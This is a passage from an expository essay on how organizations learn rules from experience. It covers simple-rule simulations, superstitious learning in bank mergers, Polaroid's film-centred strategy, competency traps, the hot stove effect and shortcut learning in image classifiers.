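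The rule 0?1?10???0, for example, fixes five positions and leaves the other five to improvisation, which might complete it as 0111100110. Seven of these ten actions match the opportunity 0110101010, so the firm succeeds if the market requires six. The *amount of structure* is the number of fixed positions, and Davis and colleagues call rules with three to five of them simple. Every action uses some of the firm's limited attention, and improvised actions use more. Each run lasted 200 steps, and the researchers averaged 30 or 50 runs for each setting.

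In the basic experiment, firms did best with three fixed positions out of ten. Having too few hurt more than having too many, partly because following a rule leaves the firm more attention for further opportunities.

The researchers then varied four features of the market. Faster arrival of opportunities raised performance, and opportunities that required more correct actions lowered it. Making opportunities harder to perceive correctly lowered the best performance a firm could reach. None of these changes moved the best amount of structure. Only unpredictability did, by which Davis and colleagues mean the lack of a pattern in the opportunities. If a feature is 1 with probability $p$, its unpredictability is

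$$U = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 0.72 when 80% of features are 1s and reaches its maximum of 1 at an even split.

A short calculation shows why the pattern matters. The simulation gives rules the same proportion of 1s as the market, so a fixed position matches a feature with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. An improvised action matches half the time. With $k$ fixed positions, the expected number of correct actions is therefore

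$$5+k\left(p^2+(1-p)^2-\tfrac12\right).$$

In the 80% market, this comes to $5+0.18k$, so each fixed position adds a little accuracy. At an even split it is 5 for any $k$, so fixed positions save attention but don't improve accuracy. In either market, an attempt that needs six correct actions will fail if five of the firm's fixed positions are wrong for the opportunity, however well the firm improvises the rest.

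In the more predictable market, the gain in accuracy partly offset this disadvantage, and a wide range of structures performed about equally well. In the unpredictable market, the best amount of structure was lower, and performance dropped noticeably with even a small departure from it.

Davis and colleagues also summarize the trade-off in a formula. They let efficiency grow with structure $x$ as $\ln x$ and flexibility shrink as $1/x$, so that performance is

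$$A(x)=\frac{\ln x}{x}.$$

The formula peaks at $x=e$, or about 2.7, and declines more slowly with too much structure than with too little. It matches the simulation well, but the researchers had also tried other forms, including straight lines, that did not reproduce the results. The formula therefore summarizes the simulation but adds little independent support.

The model also leaves out much of what makes rules risky. Davis and colleagues gave the simulated firms rules that had already been learned, each suited to at least some opportunities. The mix of 1s and 0s stays the same throughout a run, so even the most unpredictable market has fixed statistics. The results therefore cover variety within a stable market, but not what happens to a firm when its market no longer resembles the one in which it learned its rules. The simulation also measures structure by how much each rule specifies,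 whereas Bingham and Eisenhardt used their interviews to count how many rules a firm had.

### How far six firms can take the argument

Bingham and Eisenhardt chose their six firms from a larger study of 12 because the six showed explicit learning over several market entries. The finding that all six learned rules therefore can't be used to estimate how common such learning is. The firms also had to earn more than half their revenue abroad and to have entered at least four countries, which excluded any firm whose rules had ruined it in its second country.

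The paper has no comparison group and leaves the effect of rules on performance to other papers, so it can't show that U-Analytics or F-Supplysoft did better because they deleted rules. Bingham and Eisenhardt cite their 2007 study with Nathan Furr, in which firms with more rules of this kind had better-performing processes. That finding supports learning rules but seems to conflict with the advice to keep them few. The finding and the advice could both be right if most firms in the earlier study had too few rules.

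The method may also have favored short, general lessons, because the interviewers asked directly for lessons from one country that the firm had used in another, and the researchers counted only those that people thought relevant to several entries. Requiring two independent accounts guards against one executive's private theory, but a whole team can misread its experience in the same way, which is how superstitious learning develops. The study is more convincing on the narrower finding that these firms could state their rules, used them in later countries and deliberately dropped some. The researchers followed some entries as they happened, so this finding does not rest on memory alone.

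Bingham and Eisenhardt rely on research like the contests between take-the-best and regression for their claim that simple rules are more accurate than careful analysis. Vuori and Vuori challenged this reliance in *Heuristics in the strategy context* (2014). They examined four ways rules were supposed to help strategists: by standing in for a mass of related information, by letting a firm act before an opportunity passes, by giving direction while leaving room to improvise, and by coordinating people. Only the first comes directly from Gigerenzer's research, and they argued that strategy differs fundamentally from the settings he studied. Guercini and Lechner, in *New challenges for business actors and positive heuristics*, summarize the criticism as saying that accuracy is a weaker argument for using rules in strategic decisions, and that rules may help most in carrying out a strategy already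 chosen. They object that this separates thinking from doing, when firms often work out a strategy while acting on it.

Bingham and Eisenhardt (2014), in *Response to Vuori and Vuori’s commentary on “Heuristics in the strategy context”*, compared their approach with Gigerenzer's and with Tversky and Kahneman's "heuristics-and-biases" tradition, which studies the errors that rules of thumb cause. They presented the three as complementary. Their original paper had already distinguished take-the-best, which uses cues anyone could use to answer questions that have a correct answer, from a firm's rules, which are specific to that firm and help it choose among a stream of varied opportunities.

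That contrast supports the critics on accuracy. Researchers can check a guess about the populations of Hamburg and Cologne against the census, but they can't test the rule "enter English-speaking markets" without results from the countries U-Analytics never entered. The success of take-the-best makes it plausible that a crude rule could serve a firm well after five entries, but it doesn't show that this one did. The arguments from speed and coordination are stronger because they don't require the rule to be more accurate than analysis. U-Analytics responded quickly to Australia, whether or not it was the best choice.

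### How managers come to have such rules

*A simple rule is born* (Atanasiu, Ruotsalainen and Khapova, 2023) describes four steps by which chief executives form these rules. Events clash with a flawed assumption, and the executive realizes what was wrong, puts the lesson into words and shares it in the firm. Feelings help to start and steer the process, and the rules tend to form in pairs. S-Security's experience in Hong Kong fits this account well, including the pair of rules, but the language rule at U-Analytics fits badly because it seems to have started from something the founder already knew.

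Firms can also write rules on purpose. Furr, Eisenhardt and Bingham (2020), in *Simple rules for a world of change*, stress that experience alone does not produce rules and that people have to deliberately turn lessons into rules and share them. Kratochvil, Gruenauer and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberate simple rule creation and use*, studied an established company that tried this. The company, which they call Twist-A, is the Austrian branch of a group with more than 80,000 employees that sells assembly and fastening materials. In 2016 its 42 stores earned about a third less than comparable German ones, and its managers were working through many complicated guidelines and checklists to open more.

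Twist-A's managing director had read about simple rules and wrote a master's thesis on opening and running stores. He filmed 15 discussions with managers about their experience, and the company drew its rules from lessons like these. Managers checked the rules with colleagues across the company before adopting them, and the director kept promoting and updating them. By 2021 Twist-A had 65 stores. The growth can't be credited to the rules with any confidence, because the company was already opening stores before it had them and the study follows only one company.

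Kratochvil and colleagues found that one of the hardest parts was establishing that a rule led to the result managers wanted. A long-established company has plenty of experience, but so many things happened at once that it may struggle to tell which of them brought success. They warn that a simple rule becomes risky when managers have misread the experience behind it or that experience is out of date.

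## Banks that learned the wrong lessons from mergers

Managers who have misread their experience usually don't know it, because a wrong lesson can feel as convincing as a right one. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, call this *superstitious learning*, in which "the subjective experience of learning is compelling" but the learner is mistaken about which actions led to which outcomes. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, traces the idea to an experiment that the psychologist B. F. Skinner published in 1948. Skinner dropped food into pigeons' cages at regular intervals, whatever the birds did, and they began to repeat what they had been doing when the food first appeared, such as walking in circles. Zollo looked for something similar in American banks that bought other banks.

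### When everything seems to work

According to Levitt and March, superstitious learning often arises when a firm would judge its results much the same way whatever it had done, yet still feels that it is learning. In very good times, almost any way of working succeeds, so the firm credits the one it happened to use. The same thing happens if its targets are low or its executives present every result as good. In very bad times, or when targets are out of reach, every way of working fails and the firm keeps switching from one to another.

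Firms that adjust their targets to past results can have the same problem. A target that follows results closely is always near the current level, so beating it is largely chance. If the target adjusts very slowly, a firm can stay above or below it for years.

Good times can firmly fix a habit, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a bank has two ways of absorbing the banks it buys, A and B. It puts one ticket for each in a hat and, before each merger, draws a ticket to choose the method. It then returns the ticket and, if the merger counts as a success, adds another of the same kind. In a boom, every merger counts as a success. After ten mergers, all 11 possible splits between A and B are equally likely, so the chance that the bank has used one method at least nine times is 4 in 11, or 36%, compared with 2% if it had tossed a coin each time. These odds are the same even if B is the worse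 method, as long as every merger still counts as a success.

Another bank in the same boom could just as easily settle on the other method. Such banks favor neither method on average, but they differ widely from one another, so the learning has high statistical variance. The bank's routine is simple and looks steady to people inside the bank, but it lacks the robustness to noise that makes tallying or the equal split useful.

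### Confidence that outruns competence

In Zollo's explanation, experience builds both competence and confidence, but the two can grow at different rates. By competence he means an understanding of which decisions lead to which results. If competence grows faster, he calls the learning "humble". His example is Intel, whose managers aren't sure why their chip factories work so well and so copy each one exactly, down to the color of the walls. If confidence grows faster, he says the firm is in a *confidence trap*. The name echoes the competency trap, in which a firm keeps using an inferior procedure because it has practice with it.

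Mergers make such traps likely because their results are hard to judge. Once the buyer has absorbed the other firm, that firm no longer has separate accounts. Managers who can't measure how well they did may use the number of mergers they have done as a proxy for skill. Levitt and March were mainly concerned with people who misjudge the causes of a result, and Zollo adds that people may not know what the result was.

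He proposed two tests for a confidence trap. The weaker test is whether a firm's next merger goes worse when its managers think more highly of their past mergers. The stronger test is whether this negative link grows as the firm completes more mergers. If experience taught managers to judge themselves accurately, the link should weaken instead.

### Twenty-nine banks and 167 mergers

Zollo interviewed 45 decision-makers at 12 banks and then, in 1996, sent a questionnaire to the 250 largest bank holding companies in the United States. Of these, 164 had made acquisitions since 1985 and were still independent, and 51 replied. He dropped four for incomplete answers and 18 that had made too few acquisitions, which left 29 banks and 167 mergers between 1986 and 1995.

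One person at each bank, usually the head of acquisitions or of integration, rated its mergers on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo measured *past success* as the share of a bank's earlier mergers that received one of the top two ratings, and *experience* as the number of earlier mergers. *Written lessons* is the number of manuals, checklists, planning models and similar tools the bank had developed for acquisitions. *Varied experience* is the average difference in quality between all pairs of banks it had acquired, with quality judged by profitability before the purchase. A bank that made four purchases of equal quality scores zero, and one that bought two banks rated 2 and two rated 4 scores about 1.3.

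Zollo measured the result of each merger by the buyer's share price over the following three years, compared with companies of similar size and ratio of market value to book value. The managers' ratings of their mergers had almost no correlation with these returns (0.06). Either the managers were poor judges of their own mergers, or the share price of a whole bank reflects too many other things to measure one merger. Zollo's argument relies on the first explanation, but the second is also plausible, especially for small purchases.

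The full model predicts the return from past success, experience, written lessons and variety, from the combinations of past success with each of the other three, and from controls such as the size of the two banks and how far they overlapped geographically. Let $E$, $C$ and $H$ be experience, written lessons and variety, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Zollo's estimates then imply that one standard deviation more past success changes the three-year return by

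$$-0.14 - 0.18E + 0.19C + 0.14H.$$

A standard deviation is about 38 percentage points of past success, ten mergers, or four written tools.

| Bank making the purchase | Change in three-year return with one standard deviation more past success |
|---|---|
| Average on all three | −14 points |
| More experience | −32 points |
| More written lessons | +5 points |
| More varied experience | 0 |
| More experience and more written lessons | −13 points |

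"More" in the table means one standard deviation above average. The data pass both of Zollo's tests: banks that thought well of their past mergers did worse in the next one, and this gap was more than twice as large among banks with more experience. These effects are large. Adding the three combinations to the model raised the share of variation in returns that it explains from 24% to 34%. The journal version of the study, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009), reports the same pattern.

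Zollo concludes that a bank one standard deviation above average in written lessons avoids the problem. This is true of a bank with average experience, but a very experienced bank would still have most of the problem, as the table's last row shows. He argues that writing lessons down makes people spell out their reasoning and share their mistakes. But his measure counts tools such as staffing models and checklists, which a bank can have without anyone having asked why an earlier merger went wrong. Banks with many such tools may simply have been better run.

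### Other ways to read the numbers

Zollo's own worry about his first test was regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. He devised the second test partly to deal with it. In fact, regression to the mean is a weak rival even to the first test. Suppose each merger's result is the bank's lasting skill plus luck, $y_t = s + e_t$, with luck independent from one merger to the next. The covariance between a bank's average past result and its next one is then

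$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar y_{\text{past}},\, y_{\text{next}}) = \operatorname{Var}(s) \ge 0.$$

A bank that did well early through luck can fall back toward the average, but luck gives no reason to expect it to do worse than other banks. The objection that luck explains the results would be stronger if Zollo had compared each bank only with its own average, because early good luck would then make later results look poor.

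Zollo's other rival explanation, that managers who think their last mergers went badly may work harder on the next one, is harder to dismiss. In the full model, ten more mergers were associated with returns 11 points lower at banks one standard deviation above average in past success, but 25 points higher at banks equally far below it. Because the model fits one straight-line relationship to both groups, the stronger test can't distinguish overconfidence at satisfied banks from continued learning at dissatisfied ones. A 2002 study by Hayward that Zollo cites fits either explanation, since firms with small losses on earlier acquisitions did better in the next one than firms with gains.

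Another weakness is that managers gave their ratings in 1996, after they had seen how the later mergers went, and a recent failure might have made earlier mergers look better by comparison. Nobody measured confidence directly. The three-year periods also overlap when a bank buys often, so the 167 mergers provide less evidence than 167 independent cases would. When Zollo adjusted for the most frequent buyers, the results did not change much. The study is good evidence that satisfaction with past mergers predicted worse results in later ones, but weaker evidence that overconfidence was the reason.

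### A little experience and a lot

Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999), in *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance*, had already found a U-shaped relation between experience and performance across 449 acquisitions. Buyers with no experience did well, those with a little did worse, and those with a lot did well again. Acquisitions also performed better the more they resembled the buyer's earlier ones.

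They argue that a firm draws lessons from its first acquisition without learning where those lessons stop applying. It then applies them to its next targets, including ones that differ in important ways. It learns to tell which cases are alike only after more acquisitions. A firm that has never made an acquisition avoids the mistake because it has nothing to generalize from.

One example is the tobacco company Philip Morris, which bought the Miller Brewing Company in 1969 and successfully absorbed it. About a decade later it bought the soft drink maker 7-Up, whose products its managers considered reasonably similar to Miller's beers, and used the same integration and marketing strategies. Philip Morris lost $25 million and eventually sold the business. Both acquired companies sold bottled drinks to a mass market, but that similarity did not mean the same strategies would work.

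The U-shape doesn't prove that firms go through these stages. Firms that are bad at acquisitions may stop making them, so the very experienced group could consist largely of firms that were good from the start. Haleblian and Finkelstein also inferred from the pattern of results that managers had misapplied a lesson, rather than observing it directly.

The wider evidence also gives little support to the idea that experience does harm on average. Langosch and Tumlinson's *Does Experience Improve Acquisition Performance?* combined 89 studies covering 83,132 deals and found a small positive correlation of 0.03 between experience and performance. The correlation was indistinguishable from zero in studies that used share prices, as Zollo's study and Haleblian and Finkelstein's did. But such a correlation can miss a U-shaped relationship, or a case like Zollo's, where experience helped some banks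 and hurt others.

The correlation between experience and performance was higher, at 0.13, in the 14 studies where managers assessed the performance of their own deals. Langosch and Tumlinson suggest that this is because experience helps with difficulties that outside investors can't see. Zollo's theory would also explain the higher correlation, since experienced managers in a confidence trap would rate their deals too highly. The combined data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The correlation was also higher in studies that covered many industries than in studies of a single industry. It reached 0.14 in the 15 studies that covered cross-border deals in many industries and did not measure performance by share prices. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that applying lessons from one industry to another is generally harmful.

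### Similar targets and varied experience

Haleblian and Finkelstein found that firms do better when they buy more of what they have bought before, while Zollo found that banks were safer when their purchases had varied. These findings are compatible. A rule learned from earlier purchases carries over when the next purchase shares the conditions that made the rule work, and a varied record gives managers a chance to find out what those conditions were.

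A bank that buys a weak competitor will usually replace its procedures, while one that buys a healthy competitor may want to keep them. To managers who have bought ten weak banks and no healthy ones, replacing everything looks like the way to run a merger. They couldn't tell from those purchases that the rule depends on the acquired bank being weak. The robot that had only seen the purple cup with the left target had the same problem. Buying a few healthy banks would break the pattern, even though every purchase would still be a bank.

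Later work supports the value of relevant experience. Finkelstein and Haleblian (2002), in *Understanding Acquisition Performance*, again found better results from similar acquisitions, using data from 96 organizations. *Learning-by-doing*, a study of US firms' complete acquisition histories, found that companies buying outside their industry did better if they had bought in the target's industry before. They were also better at picking targets that fitted their business. Nadolska and Barkema (2007), in *Learning to internationalise*, studied 1,038 foreign acquisitions by 25 firms and concluded that firms become truly successful abroad only once they learn which parts of their knowledge apply in new settings.

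Some of the variety can come from other firms. Zollo cites *Network Learning* (1999), in which Beckman and Haunschild proposed that companies learn by sampling the experience of their network partners. Varied experience among those partners reduced the risk of overpaying. But Levitt and March warn that firms tend to overestimate how much independent experience they gain this way, since part of what they hear repeats what they already knew.

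Spacing out deals may also help. *Slower Company Acquisition Pace Can Boost Corporate Values* (UC Riverside School of Business, 2025) describes a study, co-written by Haleblian, in which firms that left more time between acquisitions had better stock market results. That would make sense if managers need to see how one merger turns out before they use it as a model. A bank that buys another bank every year will make two more purchases before it knows the three-year result of the first.

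A routine for integrating acquisitions can fail even when a company buys within a familiar industry. The American bank Banc One had long experience of moving the banks it acquired onto its own computer systems. In Colorado it bought a bank that had already started moving to new systems, and tried to complete that change and its own conversion at the same time. A long period of instability and inefficiency followed. The target was a bank like the others, but its half-finished computer project made the difference. Zollo attributes the trouble partly to overconfidence in established routines, though one failure can't show that overconfidence was a cause.

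## Polaroid and other firms whose rules outlived their markets

Polaroid's managers believed that the company made its money on film, and for decades it had. They were right about their past, whereas the bankers in Zollo's study may have misread why their mergers succeeded. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied Polaroid's response to digital imaging and argued that managers' beliefs shape how well a firm adapts to new technology.

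### The money in film

Polaroid sold instant cameras and film, at first making a profit on both. It then cut camera prices to win more users and charged more for film, much as a company might sell razors cheaply to make money on blades. Davies's *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides that draws on the case study, puts the company's sales growth at 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. Film was so profitable partly because nobody else could sell it. Polaroid had no competitor in instant photography until Kodak entered in 1976, and it had forced Kodak out by 1985. Kodak later paid $925 million in damages.

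Over time, Polaroid came to treat its pricing plan as a fact about the whole industry. Davies quotes the view that in photography "all the money is in the software", meaning the film. Polaroid could never have learned from its own accounts that this belief was wrong, because a company that sells its cameras at or below cost will always find that they make no profit.

Polaroid set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 digital imaging took more than 40% of its research budget. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti recounted that the group tried in the mid-1980s to build a digital instant camera that printed its own pictures, but neither the sensors nor the printing was good enough. The group then worked on a camera without a printer, and by 1993 it had a working megapixel prototype for consumers, arguably the first of its kind.

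The managers expected the market to change, too. In 1993 a spokesman predicted that photography would shrink from 95% of the business to "not much more than 50 percent" within a decade (*Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff*, The Christian Science Monitor). But the company still expected customers to buy film and then scan the prints. *Polaroid into digital* describes a sheet sent to shareholders in 1991 that showed a Polaroid camera, a Polaroid print, a scanner, a computer and a laser printer.

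A digital camera needs no film, so senior managers saw no way to make money from it. The digital imaging group wanted to sell it anyway and lost the argument. The managers moved the group to a digital X-ray machine, which failed. This was probably Helios, a printer for medical images, which fitted Polaroid's old business model better because a printer needs supplies. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a large-format Helios began shipping in late 1995, six years after Polaroid first showed the system to radiologists, and the division that included it lost $190 million in a year. Polaroid did not sell its own digital camera, the PDC-2000, until 1996, for $3,000 to $5,000. The company went bankrupt in 2001.

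As long as every camera used film, the rules "sell film" and "sell people a way to take pictures" led to the same decisions. The digital camera was the first product for which the two rules led to different decisions, as happened in the robot trials that paired the left target with the green cup. Unlike the robot, Polaroid had people who noticed the difference and pointed it out.

Kim's *Why Successful Companies Fail* cites Polaroid as an example of a firm trapped by its own competence, and finds in a simulation that investing earlier in research lowers the risk of collapse. That remedy doesn't fit Polaroid well, because the company was spending two-thirds of its research budget on digital imaging by 1996, yet more than 90% of its 1997 revenue still came from established products.

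### Airlines and truckers after deregulation

One company can't show whether success generally makes firms slow to change. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) examined two American industries whose rules changed suddenly. The government controlled prices and entry for airlines until 1978 and for trucking firms until 1980. The study followed 25 airlines and 125 trucking firms from five years before deregulation to five years after.

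They measured past success by each firm's return on sales compared with the industry median. To measure *persistence*, they chose seven ratios in each industry that they expected deregulation to change, such as airlines' marketing expenses per mile or truckers' average length of haul. The less a firm's ratios varied in the five years after deregulation, the more persistent they considered it. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which 168 students played a business game designed to mirror the same situation.

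| Group | Effect of past success on persistence | Effect of persistence on change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 airlines | 0.83 | −0.82 |
| 125 trucking firms | 0.24 | −0.13 |
| 168 students | 0.40 | −0.74 |

The figures are in standard deviations. Trucking firms that were one standard deviation more successful before deregulation were 0.24 standard deviations more persistent afterwards, controlling for size, mix of business and changes of chief executive. The −0.13 for trucking firms is only borderline significant.

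The link between success and persistence is fairly convincing, but the evidence that persistence did harm is weaker. Regression to the mean was a poor objection to Zollo's study of banks, but it is a good one here, because Audia and colleagues compared each firm's performance with its own past, and the firms with the best past results were also the persistent ones. The published correlations for the trucking firms allow a rough check. Past success had a correlation of 0.25 with persistence and −0.44 with the change in performance, while persistence had a correlation of −0.12 with that change. Holding past success constant, the effect of persistence is

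$$\frac{-0.12-(0.25)(-0.44)}{1-0.25^2}\approx -0.01.$$

Among trucking firms that had been equally successful, the persistent ones did about as well after deregulation as the others. For the airlines, past success and persistence had a correlation of 0.68, and 25 companies are too few to separate their effects with any confidence.

The measure of persistence also has a problem. It records how much a firm's ratios changed after deregulation, so an airline that overhauled its strategy in the first few months and then kept the new one would count as persistent.

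Other research has found harm both in keeping an old strategy and in changing it. Audia and colleagues cite studies of railroads, savings and loan associations and liberal arts colleges in which organizations that kept their old strategies after a major change did worse. But Kim and McIntosh, in *The Faster, The Better?*, also studied trucking deregulation and concluded that changing strategy was not enough to ensure survival and that hasty change could hurt. *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia* addresses the opposite pattern, in which successful organizations move in new directions and then fail. It proposes that a long record of beating competitors makes managers overestimate how well their organization can change. Besides making some firms too attached to an old rule, success may therefore make others too confident about a new one.

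### A phone company run by students

In the business game, each student ran a cellular phone company for 13 simulated years, starting with 7% of the market and aiming for 25%. For eight years the market grew by 20% to 30% a year, and the way to gain share was to enter new regions, buy radio capacity, and keep increasing advertising and the sales force. Then the government opened the regions to competition, and growth slowed to between 12% and 14% a year. Advertising and sales staff now brought in fewer customers, and the best strategies were price cuts and alliances.

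Audia and colleagues randomly assigned the students to low, moderate or high success by giving some of them better advice at the start. The more successful students kept increasing advertising and sales staff for longer after the change, and their profits fell further the longer they persisted. The size of that fall is weak evidence about real markets, since the researchers had designed the game so that the old strategy would stop working. Because the assignment was random, the experiment is stronger evidence than the industry data that success causes persistence. But the students in the successful groups had also received more detailed suggestions about strategy, so some may simply have kept following advice.

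The game showed more about why people persist. Successful students were more satisfied, set higher goals, and had more confidence in themselves and in the old strategy. Once the researchers accounted for these attitudes and for the information the students sought, the direct effect of success on persistence fell from 0.40 to 0.12 and was no longer significant.

Students could buy reports for $25,000 each, including opinions from executives who had supported the company's founder and from others who had questioned his judgment. Successful students bought about as many reports as the rest, but slightly fewer from the founder's critics. Most students also knew that the government had changed the rules, but this knowledge made no difference to how long they persisted. Polaroid's managers likewise knew that digital imaging was coming, and they overruled critics among their own employees.

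### When practice makes the worse procedure pay better

A firm can keep following an old rule without being stubborn. In a competency trap, a firm gets better results from an inferior procedure than from a superior one it has hardly tried, only because it has had more practice with the inferior one.

Suppose an old procedure pays 4 the first time a firm uses it and 1 more with each further use, up to 10. A new procedure pays 6 the first time and also improves by 1 with each use, but it can reach 14. A firm with no experience of either would do better with the new one from the first day. A firm that has already mastered the old one faces these figures:

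| Use of the new procedure | Old pays | New pays | Total gain or loss from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| 2nd | 10 | 7 | −7 |
| 3rd | 10 | 8 | −9 |
| 4th | 10 | 9 | −10 |
| 5th | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| 6th | 10 | 11 | −9 |
| 7th | 10 | 12 | −7 |
| 8th | 10 | 13 | −4 |
| 9th | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| 10th | 10 | 14 | +4 |

A firm that tries the new procedure once and compares results will go back to the old one. Unlike a bank caught in superstitious learning, the firm has measured both payoffs correctly, but it makes the mistake of comparing a procedure it has practiced with one it hasn't.

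Levitt and March point out that a firm is less likely to stay trapped if the new procedure is much better. If it returned 11 on the first use, the firm would switch at once. Learning speed has two opposite effects. Improving quickly at a new procedure lowers the risk. If each use added 3 instead of 1, later gains would make up for the early shortfall by the fourth use. But choosing quickly between procedures raises the risk, because the firm gives up on the new one before practice can help.

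Staying with the old procedure is sometimes the right choice, though. If the firm expects to use either procedure only eight more times, switching loses money. Whether staying is a trap depends on how long the new procedure will be useful, which the firm usually has to guess.

### Practices that firms drop too soon

A firm can also reject a good practice because of early bad luck. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

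Suppose 100 firms try a practice that pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. It earns 0.2 per try on average, so all of them should keep it. About 40 lose on the first try. If they drop it, they never find out that it pays. The other 60 or so carry on and, with enough tries, learn its true value. The average belief across all 100 firms is then

$$0.4(-1)+0.6(0.2)=-0.28,$$

although the true value is +0.2. Every result was an honest sample of the practice, yet the firms' beliefs are biased in the statistical sense, because bad luck stopped the sampling and good luck did not. This bias brings no gain in steadiness either. If every firm had continued, all of them would have ended up with the same correct answer.

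Patience helps less than one might expect. Suppose instead that a firm drops the practice only when its running total falls below zero, so that early gains protect it from later losses. Let $h$ be the probability that the total ever falls one point below its current level. Either the next try loses, or it wins and the total must then fall by two points, so

$$h=0.4+0.6h^2.$$

The applicable solution is $h=2/3$, so about 67 of the 100 firms eventually give up a profitable practice, most of them after a bad start.

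Firms tend to correct the opposite mistake, which is adopting a bad practice. If the practice paid +1 with a probability of only 0.4, about 40 firms would start with a gain and keep going, but they would soon learn from further tries that it loses money. Denrell showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias also arises when a learner tries an option less often after bad results, without giving it up completely. Firms can therefore look afraid of risk and change without disliking either, and reinforcement learning systems can narrow their behavior in a similar way.

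### Exploring and exploiting

Firms could avoid both problems by sometimes using a procedure that doesn't look like the best one. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, called this *exploration*, which includes search, experiment and play, and contrasted it with *exploitation*, the use and refinement of what an organization already knows. A firm that only explores has many half-developed ideas and isn't much good at any of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a merely adequate method.

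March argued that learning from results leads firms to favor exploitation because its returns are more certain, come sooner, and appear closer to the people who did the work. A better film coating might raise profits within the year, while research on sensors might pay off only after ten years or in another department, if it pays off at all.

He illustrated the value of slow learning with a simulation. Fifty people hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts, and their organization has an official set of beliefs, which starts out blank. Everyone gradually adopts the official beliefs, while those beliefs shift toward the majority view among the people who know more than the organization does. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, some of which may be false.

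In the model, organizations ended up knowing more when people adopted the official beliefs slowly. An organization can learn only from people who disagree with it, and quick learners stop disagreeing before it has learned what they know. For the same average speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group. The slow learners contributed more of the new knowledge, but the fast learners benefited more from it, so nobody had a personal reason to learn slowly. The facts never changed in this version, so an organization can settle on its rules too early even in a stable world.

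Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, named three things that learning firms tend to overlook: distant times, distant places and failures. The firm that abandons the new procedure after one use is overlooking a distant time. Firms overlook distant places partly because they divide their work among departments. This makes learning easier, since a marketing department can test a campaign without worrying about the factory, but each department then ignores its effects on the others. Firms overlook failures partly because they promote managers whose methods worked, and those managers keep their influence after the methods stop working. Levinthal and March concluded that firms should expect less of learning, not that they should give up on it.

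### Was keeping the old rule reasonable?

Polaroid's belief was easier to defend before anyone knew how digital photography would turn out. CNN Money (1991) reported that good 35-millimeter film could record up to 80 million dots per image, compared with about 300,000 for the best electronic sensors in camcorders and electronic cameras. Even a megapixel camera was far behind film on that measure. Polaroid also had a profitable film business to protect, and any product that took sales from film had to earn enough to make up for the lost profit.

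Researchers disagree about why established firms struggle with such changes. Kaplan and Henderson (2005) describe many plausible but often conflicting explanations, including fear of losing existing sales. According to Cambridge Judge Business School (2008), Munir traces Polaroid's troubles to the SX-70 instant camera of 1972, a celebrated product that heavily burdened the company's organization and strategy. According to Davies, the camera took eight and a half years and $500 million to develop. Kodak is an even more famous film company said to have failed through inertia, but *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) questions that account.

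Early sensors were poor, which was a good reason not to risk the company on digital cameras in 1991. It was a weaker reason to hold back a working camera in 1993, when Polaroid had already paid to develop it and could have tried selling it on a small scale. Protecting film sales made sense while Polaroid could keep competitors out of instant photography, but it couldn't keep them out of digital cameras. By Gavetti's account, senior managers objected mainly to the business model. Better sensors would not have resolved that objection, and Polaroid couldn't test it by selling film for more years.

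Following the old rule was expensive and risky, as the losses in the division that made Helios showed. Still, the digital camera might not have saved Polaroid. Digital cameras became a crowded business, and phones later replaced most of them, so the managers may have been right that there was little lasting money in the hardware. But they had no comparable evidence that people would keep buying the film.

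## Image classifiers that rely on texture and background

Polaroid's old rule went untested until digital cameras arrived, but researchers who study image classifiers (networks that sort pictures into categories) can create their own test cases, for example by pasting a seabird onto a photograph of a forest. Around 2018 to 2020, they ran many such tests and found that networks with excellent scores often relied on something other than the object in the picture.

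Geirhos and colleagues grouped these findings as cases of shortcut learning. They sorted the rules a network could learn into four levels, which the example of the stars and moons can illustrate.

| Kind of rule | Training pictures | New pictures from the same source | Pictures without the incidental pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails | any white pixel means "star" |
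| Overfitted | works | fails | fails | memorize each training picture |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | go by location |
| Intended | works | works | works | go by shape |

An ordinary test set therefore catches overfitted rules but not shortcuts.

Networks that recognized cows on grass failed to recognize them on a beach, and one labeled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". Others called a cat an elephant when researchers gave its outline the texture of elephant skin. People also use backgrounds, and recognize an object faster where they expect it, but they do much better than networks when the background doesn't help. Geirhos and colleagues add that collecting more data rarely removes a shortcut, since a larger collection of cow photographs still mostly shows cows on grass.

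### Birds on land and water

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a data set called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the 4,795 training pictures, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land.

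The researchers trained ResNet50, a standard image network at the time, until it classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds, it was right 97.3% of the time. Its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst out of four, was 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The failure barely affects the average because the group is so small. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the pictures, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by about half a percentage point. A network that got all of them wrong could still score 98.8%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was wider on a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize blond hair and few of the blond people were men. Average accuracy there was 94.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

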